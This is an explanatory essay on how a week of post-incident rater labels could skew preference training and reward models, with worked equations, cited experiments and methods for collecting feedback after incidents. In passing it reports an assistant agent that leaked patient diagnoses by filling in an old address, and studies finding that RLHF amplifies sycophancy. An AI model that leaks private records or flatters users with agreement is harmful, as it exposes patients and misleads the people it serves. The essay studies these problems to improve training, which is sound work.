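OpenAI has since tried to make caution more selective. Its post on how ChatGPT recognises context in sensitive conversations describes "safety summaries", which help the model detect risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. In internal tests, everyday answers were much the same with or without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference between the two sets of answers. This suggests that a developer can respond to a specific danger without making a model more cautious about everything else.

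## A worked example of one week of post-incident labels in a reward model

No developer has published figures showing how a shift in labels changes a model's behaviour, but the equations of preference training allow a rough estimate. They suggest that one week of post-incident labels could have almost no effect on a model, or could change nearly all its answers on one subject. The outcome depends mainly on what share of the labels on that subject comes from that week, and on how far the developer lets training move the model from its starting point.

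### From shifted labels to a shifted score

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk wrote their equations for months of strain among raters, but the algebra is the same for a week of alarm. Take a request like the clinic receptionist's, in which calm raters divide evenly between sending the patient list at once and checking the address first. Let p be the share of calm labels that favour checking, so p is 0.5. Let d be the amount by which alarm raises that share, and let f be the fraction of the labels that come from alarmed raters. The share of all labels that favour checking is then

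new p = (1 − f) · p + f · (p + d) = p + fd

If d is 0.15, alarmed raters choose the check 65 times in 100. This 15-point change is a little smaller than the 20-point change in the earlier version of the example.

The value of f depends on the subject. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 labels a week for five weeks, and the leak happens at the start of the fifth. Across all the data, f is 10,000/50,000, or 0.2. But comparisons about private records may be rare in ordinary weeks and common after a leak, because users ask about it and the developer orders extra labels. If the developer collects 50 of these comparisons in each of the first four weeks and 800 in the fifth, f for that subject is 800/1,000, or 0.8. The new p is 0.53 across all the data and 0.62 for comparisons about private records.

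Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. The shift therefore changes the gap by

Δr = ln[(p + fd) / (1 − p − fd)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]

When p is 0.5, the second term is zero, so the gap moves in favour of checking by ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, in the first case and by ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, in the second.

All these inputs are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that theirs are too. The equation also assumes that the reward model fits this one pair exactly. A real reward model may learn less of the shift, or it may learn more, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that reward models can turn modest skews in their training labels into stronger preferences.

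### From the score to the model's answers

If the last step of training balanced high scores perfectly against the penalty for moving away from the starting point, the trained model would give answer y with probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is the probability before this step, r(y) is the answer's score, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the equation for one answer by the equation for another removes Z. Compared with training on calm labels alone, the shift therefore multiplies the odds of checking rather than sending at once by

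e^(Δr/β)

The table gives this factor for both cases at two penalties. The numbers in brackets are how often the model would check, assuming it would have checked half the time if trained on calm labels instead.

| | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the labels are shifted (Δr = 0.12) | 1.3 (56%) | 3.3 (77%) |
| Four fifths of the labels are shifted (Δr = 0.49) | 2.7 (73%) | 134 (99%) |

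The penalty β matters so much because the factor in this example equals the odds in the labels raised to the power 1/β. At a penalty of 1, the model would check exactly as often as the raters chose checking, 53% or 62% of the time. At 0.1, training raises the odds to the tenth power, so a 12-point shift among raters becomes close to a fixed rule.

The effect also depends on how often the model would have checked after calm training. If that rate is 1%, multiplying the odds of checking by 2.7 raises it to 2.6%, and multiplying them by 134 raises it to 57%.

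Penalties well below 0.5 are common in some kinds of training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes 1 as far above the usual values for training on tasks with checkable answers, and gives 0.04 as typical. *iGRPO* (2026), a method for improving reasoning, uses no penalty because small ones made little difference. These values don't apply directly to preference training, since a penalty's effect depends on the size of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. With no penalty, the equation breaks down because the ideal model would always give the top-scoring answer. Developers stop training long before that, so the factor of 134 shows how sensitive the result is and is not a forecast.

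Experiments with other kinds of bias support the general pattern. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) simulated 60 annotators who favoured answers signed with certain names. When the answers were otherwise equal, they chose the favoured kind of name roughly 70% of the time. The model was equally likely to use either kind of name before training, but had a 96% probability of using the favoured kind afterwards. It exaggerated the annotators' preference even though it was trained directly on their labels, without a separate reward model.

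Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested the link between scores and behaviour using existing reward models. For each question where a user stated a false belief, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less often on the rest. A small tilt in the scores can therefore predict which way behaviour moves. Neither experiment involved an incident or a preference for caution, so they can't confirm the sizes in the table.

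### When the shift cancels out

If raters' judgments change independently and the changes average zero, fd also averages zero, and only chance variation is left. When raters are evenly divided on a pair, the standard error of the share is √(0.25/N), where N is the number of independent labels. That is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 labels and 0.16 percentage points for 100,000.

Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error of this kind. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The trend the researchers had predicted still appeared, though they suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

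Fear and anger could also cancel each other, if fear makes raters favour the check and anger makes them favour sending the list. Suppose fear moves half the labels 15 points towards the check and anger moves the other half 15 points towards sending the list. The share stays at 0.5, and the reward model learns nothing from either emotion. This only works if the balance is exact. If fear moves 60% of the labels and anger 40%, the share becomes 0.5 + 0.09 − 0.06, or 0.53, as in the first case above. The earlier evidence leaves it unclear whether anger would move labels towards sending the list at all, so a developer shouldn't count on the two effects cancelling.

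When an incident shifts raters' judgments in the same direction, averaging their labels does not remove the shift, even if the raters work in different countries and never speak to one another. Collecting more labels only reproduces the shift more precisely.

### A thousand raters who count as 48

Raters who work for the same vendor, with the same managers, instructions and local news, may also resemble one another in ways that have nothing to do with the answers. Survey statisticians measure the cost of such resemblance with the design effect:

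D = 1 + (n − 1) · ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each group, and ρ measures how much more alike two raters' labels are when the raters are in the same group. It is 0 if being in the same group makes no difference, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same label. Dividing the total number of raters by D gives the number of independent raters who would provide as much information.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each giving one label, with a ρ of 0.1. D is then 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured ρ among preference raters, so 0.1 is a guess, but the example shows how much a weak correlation within groups matters when the groups are large.

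The resemblance leaves the average shift, fd, unchanged but makes it harder to detect. With 1,000 independent raters, a rise from 50% to 62% would be more than seven standard errors. With the equivalent of 48 independent raters, the standard error grows from 1.6 points to 7.2, and the same rise is less than two standard errors. A developer could reasonably attribute it to an unusual week among one vendor's staff.

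Hiring more people at the same vendors hardly helps. With 10,000 raters in five groups of 2,000, the effective number rises only from 48 to 50. Dividing 1,000 raters into 100 groups of ten would raise it to 526 and make the measurement much more precise, but it would not remove a shift that the news caused in all 100 groups.

### The week as hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's labels but is not an input to the model that learns from them. The week when a rater gave a label is one example. The paper gives a similar one, in which what people want varies with the weekday or the season but the model never sees the date.

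They prove that ordinary preference training combines hidden contexts by a voting rule, the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives:

BC(a) = the average, over all answers b, of P(a preferred to b)

With unlimited data, the reward model ranks answers in this order. The ranking depends on how many comparisons an answer wins, not on how much anyone cares about the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most prefer not to read about a grant for poor students, so the model learns to leave it out, even though including it matters far more to those who need it than leaving it out matters to everyone else.

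The same rule applies to alarmed and calm raters. In the original version of the receptionist's request, 60% of calm raters preferred sending the list at once, compared with 40% of raters in the week of the leak. The reward model would reverse its ranking once more than half the labels on that request came from the leak week.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model still ranks answers by their average value to raters if the effect of hidden context on every answer is random, independent and drawn from the same distribution. Alarm about a leak does not meet this condition, because it raises the value of one kind of answer and lowers the value of another.

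### Why a test from the same week can't reveal the shift

Developers usually test a reward model by setting aside some labels and counting how often the model scores the rater's chosen answer higher. If the test labels come from the same week as the training labels, they contain the same shift, so the accuracy figure doesn't reveal it. On the receptionist's request, a reward model trained in a calm period ranks the quick answer first and one trained in the week of the leak ranks the check first, yet each agrees with 60% of the test labels from its own period.

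Testing the second model on calm labels would reveal the difference, because its predictions would match only 40% of them. Keswani and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when models trained on one session of a person's choices did worse on choices from later sessions.

Even test labels from another week may not reveal a partial shift. If 40% of the training labels on the request come from the leak week, the quick answer's lead falls from 0.41 to 0.08. It still ranks first, so accuracy doesn't change, but the trained model will be less likely to send the list right away. When Wu reversed a random 10% of a reward model's training labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. Reversing 30% did far more damage when Wu reversed the labels on the closest calls than when Wu reversed those on clear choices. An incident should also affect close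 calls most, although it would push them in one direction instead of reversing them all.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to look for hidden context without knowing what it is. Their reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. They then calculate

r² = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

where V_between is how much the average scores differ from answer to answer, and V_within is the typical spread of scores for the same answer. A low r² suggests that something besides the answers is affecting the labels. They tried this on a public dataset in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when the researchers combined them without saying which was which.

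This could detect a mixture of calm and alarmed labels, but it would not identify the leak as the cause. It would also fail if all the labels on a subject came from the leak week, since no calm labels would conflict with them.

Ferrara and colleagues prove a more general limit. If annotators differ in how much they favour some feature, such as caution, their labels show how they differ but not how much bias they all share. The expected labels are exactly the same whether everyone is biased towards caution or cautious answers really are better by the same amount. A developer who has only the leak week's labels therefore can't calculate how much of the preference for checking comes from alarm. Labels on the same pairs from a calm week would show how the two weeks differ, but not which week's judgment to trust.

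### Whether other training dilutes the shift

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk anticipate the objection that a few shifted labels will not matter because so much other material goes into a model. This objection is partly right. If the developer had ten times as many calm and alarmed labels in total, but no more from the leak week, f would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. The gap would move by 0.012, and even at a penalty of 0.1 the odds would rise by only 13%.

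The extra labels have to concern the same subject, however, because the reward model learns little about when to send patient lists from calm labels on poems and sums. In the example, comparisons about private records make up 1,000 of the 50,000 labels. If the leak affects only those, the average shift across the whole dataset is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.15, or about a quarter of a percentage point. The shift on private records would still be 12 points, so a developer who watched that average would wrongly conclude that the rest of the data had diluted the shift.

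Other reward signals can dilute the effect more reliably. If the preference score makes up half of the total score and the other half doesn't depend on whether the assistant checks, Δr is halved and the factor becomes its square root. At a penalty of 0.1, a factor of 134 falls to about 12, and a factor of 3.3 falls to about 1.8.

Later stages of training are less certain to help. Each one usually starts from the model that the previous stage produced, so that model becomes the new π_ref. If the new stage rewards correct sums and working code, and its rewards don't depend on how the assistant handles patient lists, then in the ideal equation the altered odds stay the same. The penalty helps to preserve them, because it grows as the model moves away from π_ref. In real training, learning one task can change a model's behaviour on another, but there is no reason to expect such changes to undo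 this particular shift.

Written rules are a better defence, unless people write or revise them just after an incident. Shapira and colleagues take their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models, since it may avoid annotators' biases. A rule that a company wrote in a quiet month, such as "confirm the recipient before sending diagnoses", stays the same when a leak is in the news. But if the company tightens the rule in the week of the leak, the new wording applies to every answer the rule governs, not just a fifth of them, so f in the equation becomes 1.

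### When AI judges pass the shift on

Developers now often use an AI model to compare or score the answers, and news of a leak can't affect the scores of a model that finished training beforehand. If its training included no post-incident labels, the model is a safeguard against the shift. But if a developer trained it on labels from the leak week, its scores would still reflect the shift long after the human raters had calmed down. It would also apply the shift to every answer it judged, so one week's labels could influence far more training data than they did at first.

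The most direct way for this to happen is that a judge that prefers cautious answers scores them higher. Two recent experiments found that a judge's preference can spread even when the answers are unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote sequences of numbers, and a judge instructed to love a particular animal, such as cats, chose which sequences the model should learn to prefer. After training on these choices, the model favoured that animal more than a comparison model did, and in some cases a second round strengthened the effect.

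Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar when a judge scored answers instead of choosing between them. They established an effect in 17 of 48 settings, but it was small and in most cases hardly changed which animal the model named when asked. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family of models. When they used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these tendencies reached the trained model's answers. These results show that labels and scores can carry a preference that nobody intended to teach. A preference for caution might spread more easily, because it would be plainly visible in the answers.

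Using several AI judges is a weak remedy, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the design effect to nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine provided as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they agreed. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that even 32 judges amounted to about two by the same kind of measure.

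*Judging the Judges* (2026) cautions that discarding the answers on which judges disagree could remove cases in which one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the others miss. If most of a developer's judges had learned from the leak week's labels, discarding those answers could remove the dissenting judgments of the one that had not.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a set of human labels to estimate and remove an AI judge's bias, which produced better models than mixing human and AI labels. But the method treats the human labels as the standard, so if they come from the week of the leak, the correction would add the raters' alarm to AI labels that had been free of it.

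## When and how to collect feedback after an incident

Developers can handle an urgent fault with a temporary rule and collect labels on the same comparisons twice, once in the week of the incident and again in a calm month. They can keep the two sets separate until they know how they differ. Every way of doing this has weaknesses, and nobody has yet run the experiment that would show how much the timing matters.

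### The case for fresh labels and the case for calm ones

A dangerous fault needs fixing quickly, which is the most obvious reason to ask for feedback at once, but the fix doesn't have to go through preference labels. If a company's assistant might leak records as the hospital group's agent did, each week of delay puts more patients at risk. The company can add "confirm the recipient before sending diagnoses" to the assistant's standing instructions the same day, give the rule an expiry date, and decide later whether to train the behaviour into the model. Labels collected that week can still help the company work out which requests the rule should cover.

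Raters also forget details. Six months later, they may remember the leak but not that the agent filled in an old address by itself. The ice-water experiments suggest that a sense of how bad something feels can fade within minutes.

People harmed by an incident may also know things that nobody else does. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) note in *Collective Constitutional AI* that such people are well placed to recognise harms. A patient whose diagnosis reached an employer knows which line of the record caused the harm, and a hospital clerk may know why staff had stopped reading the agent's warnings. People can't convey this knowledge by choosing between answers A and B, so a developer should also collect written or spoken accounts.

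The main argument for collecting labels from calm raters is that most of an assistant's users will be calm, while labels from one alarming week may influence it for months. Calm raters are also more likely to notice the downsides of caution, although they can underestimate harms that don't feel immediate to them.

### Seven methods compared

The table sets out the main options. A developer can combine most of them.

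| Method | What it fixes | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before collecting labels | Alarm that fades during the pause | Delay and forgotten details | Beliefs and arguments that outlast the pause |
| Label at once and again later | Shows who changed their mind, and in which direction | Paying twice, and losing raters who don't return | Raters who repeat their first answer for consistency |
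| Put the same items in every batch | Shows when a shift began and ended | A small part of every batch | Subjects that nobody thought to include |
| Record dates and rater state, and model them | Separates calm scores from alarmed ones | Extra questions and some loss of privacy | Anything else that changed in the same week |
| Cap the share of labels from one period or subject | Limits how far one week can move the model | Good new labels lose influence too | Whether the shift was a mistake |
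| Rate against rules written beforehand | Keeps the standard constant | Time to write and maintain the rules | Failures that nobody foresaw |
| Discuss before rating | Gives raters facts and other people's views | Organisers, experts and many paid hours | Alarm that the whole group shares |

Waiting is the simplest option, but the developer must decide when to resume collecting feedback. Perceived risk stayed high for about a month after some British attacks and for at least four months after another, and the initial rise didn't predict how long it would last. A developer who resumes when the labels look the way they did before the incident assumes that those earlier labels were right. The developer can avoid that assumption by resuming on a date set in advance or when news coverage falls.

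Labelling twice depends on people coming back. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 132 completed all five sessions, even though the sessions were at most a few days apart. OpenAI had more success with a single follow-up, for which 685 of roughly 1,000 participants returned to judge new answers (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). If the raters most upset by a leak are also the most likely to quit, the change measured among those who return will be too small or too large. The developer can check this by comparing the first labels of people who returned with those of people who didn't.

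Fixed items take little effort to include and provide a record from before the incident. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person rate the same answer twice. They think even a small set of repeated items would help, but don't say how small it could be. By a rough calculation, a developer needs about 95 independent labels before the leak and 95 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of people who would send the patient list at once. The items should be close calls, since answers to clear choices will hardly change, and some should concern unrelated subjects.

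Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistency checks can't reveal how raters interpret the instructions. One person may consistently read "helpful" as informative, and another as emotionally supportive. After a leak, many raters might begin to read "helpful" as "safe". Their ratings of the fixed items would shift, but the developer would have to ask them what they took the word to mean to find out why.

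A developer who records dates can put the incident into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + δw))

Here w is 1 for labels from the week of the leak and 0 for all others, and δ is how much that week changed the gap for this kind of comparison. For the receptionist's request, the gap was 0.41 in a calm week and −0.41 in the week of the leak, so δ is −0.82. After training, the developer can set w to 0 and obtain calm scores without discarding any labels. This works only if there are both calm and post-incident labels on similar comparisons, because otherwise the algorithm can't separate δ from a real difference between the answers.

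Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a label with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on what the rater had in mind. They are responding to the view that richer statistical models of this kind could absorb all the inconsistency in labels. A single δ has the same problem because it combines alarm with whatever raters learned from the leak, and setting w to 0 removes both. Asking raters about their mood might help to separate the two, but naming a feeling can change how much it influences the next judgment, so it is safer to ask after they label than before.

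A developer can cap how much any one week contributes to the labels without knowing what caused the shift. In the worked example, 200 labels on private records came from calm weeks and 800 from the week of the leak, which moved the overall share by 12 points. If the developer limits any one week to a fifth of the labels on a subject, it can use only 50 of the 800, and the shift falls to three points. Counting each of the 800 as a sixteenth of a label gives the same average with less random error. But if raters in the calm weeks had never thought of the danger, the average will still mostly reflect their ignorance under either version of the cap.

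### Rules written before the incident

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that developers should rely less on observed human choices and more on principles stated in advance. They think people are reasonably good at formulating rational principles but rather bad at following them. They also stress that many errors in observed choices don't shrink as the dataset grows. The same is true when an incident shifts many people's judgments in the same direction.

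Under this approach, a rater in the week of the leak decides which answer more closely follows the rule "confirm the recipient before sending diagnoses", rather than which is better overall. Alarm can still affect that decision, but it has less room to do so. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) shows that written rules can leave a lot open to interpretation. The company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers to sensitive prompts, and had an AI model rank the same answers according to OpenAI's published rules. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that a single sentence in the rules could support many rankings, and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

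Rules written in a quiet month are also limited by what people could imagine then. A company that had never considered an agent choosing the wrong address would have no rule about it, and its raters would again have to use their own judgment. So advance rules are most useful for kinds of failure that have happened before.

### Talking before rating

People's judgments can also improve if they learn about an issue and hear from one another first. OpenAI listed more time for deliberation among the things its own exercise lacked.

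*Collective Constitutional AI* is the best-known attempt to train a model on rules from the public. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, recruited 1,002 American adults. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

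consensus = P(agree, in group 1) × P(agree, in group 2)

A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), just below the lowest score the researchers accepted. They trained one model on rules drawn from the accepted statements and another on Anthropic's own rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

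The consensus score prevents one alarmed group from imposing a rule on a calm one, but it doesn't help when both groups are alarmed. Suppose 80% of each group would normally want an assistant to confirm every message containing medical information. The score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the rule fails. If a leak raises support to 90% in both groups, the score rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the rule passes.

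Participants in that exercise voted on statements but didn't talk to each other. Conversation can make a strong reaction stronger. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 3,000 people judged lawsuits over injuries. Each person privately chose a punishment from 0 to 8, then joined a group of six that had to reach a unanimous verdict. The verdict was usually harsher than the group's median private choice if that median was 4 or more, and more lenient if it was below 4.

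Dollar awards rose even more. In a case about a man who nearly drowned on a defective yacht, the median award was $450,000 from individuals and $1 million from groups. In 27% of cases, the group awarded at least as much as its harshest member had wanted beforehand. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) argue that awards rose because arguments for higher awards were more persuasive than arguments for lower ones.

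If raters behave like these juries, discussion would push them further towards the answer most of them already favoured. This would widen the gap between feedback collected in an ordinary week and feedback collected in the week of a leak.

The need for a unanimous verdict may have caused some of the jurors' shift. Deliberative polls don't require participants to agree. They receive balanced information, question experts and talk in small groups, then answer a questionnaire individually. Japan's government held such a poll in August 2012, 17 months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, to help decide how much nuclear power the country should use in 2030. Asahi Shimbun's *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions* gives the results for the 285 people who took part.

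| When participants answered | Supported ending nuclear power by 2030 |
|---|---|
| By telephone in July | 32.6% |
| On arrival, before the discussions | 41.1% |
| After two days of discussions | 46.7% |

Deliberation didn't soften the public's reaction to the accident. But more than half of the rise came before anyone had joined a discussion, so preparing for the event or following the news may have mattered more than talking. *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* (White, 2015) reports that anti-nuclear protests were drawing huge crowds in Tokyo at the time. The participants became better informed, but *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) reports that they found no authority they could rely on, even among nuclear specialists. A careful person who can't tell which experts to believe may reasonably want to avoid the risk, so the result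 can't show whether discussion spread alarm or gave people good reasons for it.

The timing of the exercise also affected its influence. White reports that the government published its plans for the national debate three days before the debate began, which gave supporters of nuclear power grounds to criticise it. A new government soon reversed the policy that followed the debate. A developer who wants people to trust a deliberation held after an incident should therefore choose the format and experts, and plan the recruitment, before an incident happens.

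Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum, supported by companies including Meta and Microsoft, at which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they became more open to agents acting independently if the agents had to obtain final approval. This is close to answer B, in which the assistant waits for the receptionist to confirm the address. Because the forum discussed agents in general rather than one leak, it is some evidence that the preference for checking is not just a brief reaction to an incident. But people may welcome a safeguard in principle and resent it when they are busy.

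Some of these exercises used control groups, a safeguard that a developer could copy. Alarm tends to fade on its own, so a developer who surveyed only the participants might credit the discussions with a change that time had produced. In an earlier forum on AI agents, described in Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), nearly 900 people in five countries deliberated while another 1,033 only completed the two surveys. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an American poll in October 2025 that also used control groups.

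Simulating the discussion with AI would be much cheaper, but it doesn't yet work well enough. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this against a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 simulated citizens from real participants' survey records and had them debate in groups of six. The simulated citizens reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed.

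Discussion also makes ratings within a group more alike, so each label adds less information. With groups of six and a within-group correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, so 1,000 raters provide as much information as 400 independent raters. Deliberation therefore works better for a few difficult rules than for thousands of routine comparisons.

### Asking about facts, severity and the answer separately

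All these methods work better if the developer knows why a label changed. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) observes that an ordinary label records which answer is better but not why. In the earlier formula, the choice depends on how likely a leak is, how bad it would be and how bad the delay would be. A developer can ask raters about each of these separately, as well as which answer they prefer.

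Suppose that, in the week of the leak, a rater prefers checking because they estimate the chance of a leak at one in 500. If the company's records show one in 2,000, the developer can correct the probability, keep the rater's judgment of severity, and work out whether checking is still worth the delay. Without separate answers on probability and severity, the developer could only accept or reject the whole label.

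| What differs from calm labels | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated chance of a leak | Raters learned of a danger or exaggerated it | Compare with records and tests |
| The severity of a leak | Alarm made the harm seem worse, or calm raters had underestimated it | Ask people who have experienced a leak |
| The preferred answer, but not the chance or severity | Raters now weigh the delay differently, or dislike something else about an answer | Review the instructions and ask about other features of the answers |

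Raters may not combine these considerations correctly by themselves. Economic theory recommends harsher penalties for offences that are harder to detect, but when Sunstein and his colleagues told people how likely a wrongdoer was to be caught, it didn't change the punishment they chose. Outraged raters might also neglect the chance of harm, although that isn't the same as the chance of being caught.

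In Sunstein's work, people agreed closely when they rated outrage on a scale with a fixed top and bottom, but their awards in dollars varied enormously. He attributes the variation to the lack of a shared reference point for dollar amounts. A developer asking about severity should therefore use a short scale with descriptions beside several of the points. However, a 6 on such a scale can't be multiplied by a probability. To learn whether a leak is 1,000 or 100,000 times as bad as a delay, the developer would have to ask a smaller group for direct comparisons and expect their answers to vary widely.

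OpenAI's CoVal project shows that asking separate questions is practical on a larger scale. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt, then rated six criteria, such as whether an answer should present both sides, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add criteria. Scores built from these criteria predicted a little over 60% of individual raters' choices between new answers, compared with 50% for guessing. The criteria captured only part of what people wanted, so a developer would still need to keep the choices too.

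The extra questions can change raters' answers. In a small trial for *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, five computer science students worked through the considerations behind their judgments, and one realised how much they cared that a model should not pose as human. The change may be an improvement, but labels collected with the extra questions aren't comparable to those collected without them. The developer should ask a random portion of raters the extra questions, both in calm weeks and after an incident.

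### The missing experiment

None of this shows how much an incident changes preference labels. An experiment could do so, provided the developer prepares it before the incident:

1. The developer chooses comparisons on several subjects where incidents are likely, such as private records and payments, together with unrelated ones such as poems and sums. It saves the exact answers and instructions.
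2. It recruits a panel and randomly assigns each person to label either within days of the next major incident or several months after it.
3. When the incident happens, the first group labels the comparisons on the affected subject and the unrelated ones. The second group labels the same items later, unless a similar incident has occurred in the meantime.
4. The developer trains a reward model on each group's labels, uses each to train a copy of the same language model, and compares how the two behave.

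Random assignment prevents differences between the two groups of people from explaining the result. The unrelated comparisons take care of general changes over time, such as raters becoming more tired or more familiar with AI. The effect of the incident is

(early share − late share, affected subject) − (early share − late share, unrelated subjects)

where each share is the percentage of labels that favour the more cautious answer. For unrelated comparisons, the developer would have to decide beforehand which answer counts as more cautious, or pick another feature likely to drift, such as length.

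The number of labels depends on the smallest shift worth finding. Three points is a sensible target, since a shift of that size among evenly divided raters moved the model's behaviour from 50% to 77% under the weaker penalty in the worked example. For an 80% chance of detecting it between two groups, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.03²

or about 4,350 independent labels. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success, and the 0.25 from raters being evenly divided. Subtracting the change on unrelated subjects adds random error, which doubles the requirement to about 8,700 in each of the four combinations of group and subject, or 34,800 in all. A 12-point shift would need only a sixteenth as many.

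Labels from the same person are not independent. If each rater labels 20 comparisons of a given kind and the correlation between those labels is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95 and the total rises to about 68,000. At two minutes a comparison and the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid, that comes to about $27,000. Experts would cost far more, and correlation between raters at the same vendor would raise the total further, but the expense is small for a company that already buys labels in bulk. It is harder to have everything ready when an incident occurs.

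The basic design would measure the combined effect of alarm and information. To separate them, the developer would need more labels, with some raters reading a dry summary of the leak and others watching an interview with a patient. The developer would also need to repeat the experiment after other incidents, because public reactions to the British attacks varied so much.

### Which judgment should count

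Suppose the experiment finds a difference and the raters agree on the facts, but they still prefer checking when they are alarmed and sending at once when they are calm. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should then follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average of the two, or neither.

Averaging alarmed and calm labels has little benefit here, even though it seems fair. If the labels balance exactly, the reward model scores the two answers equally, and the assistant may check one patient list and send the next without checking, which neither group of raters asked for. In practice, the balance would also depend on how many labels the company happened to buy each week.

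A more promising standard is what people endorse on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to lasting values. It mainly addresses how AI systems change what people want, and argues that such changes should rest on sound information and be ones people endorse on reflection. The same test could apply to changes that news causes. A rater's wish for a check might be a momentary want for reassurance or a lasting belief that patients should control who sees their records. The developer could show the rater both of their labels, with the facts and the best reason for each, and ask which one they stand by.

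However, people's state of mind also affects their judgment when they reflect. Asking only in a calm month unfairly favors the calm judgment, because raters may no longer grasp how bad a leak would feel. It would be better to ask both soon after an incident and in a calm month, and to give most weight to judgments that raters endorse each time. Some disagreements will remain, and Kanwal and Tran note that the way someone asks a question helps form the preference it is meant to measure.

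Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it is unclear what aligning an AI system with a person's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict. They propose that a system should instead meet standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For the clinic's assistant, that includes the receptionist and the visiting doctor, and also the patients, who bear most of the harm from a leak and may never have labelled anything.

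Those people might well reject both original answers. They could agree that the assistant should compare the doctor's address with the clinic's directory, send the list at once if it matches, and ask the receptionist only if it doesn't. This would prevent most misdirected messages with very little delay. So when alarmed and calm raters keep disagreeing, a developer should check whether a third answer would satisfy both before deciding whose judgment to follow.

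If no such answer exists, someone has to choose. Timing also affects negotiation, since patients may demand more in the week of a leak than a year later. It is reasonable to favor the judgment people make while alarmed if a mistake would be severe and irreversible, such as when a diagnosis reaches an employer, and the judgment they make when calm if the main harm is inconvenience. The developer should publish the choice with its reasons and set a date for asking the same people again.
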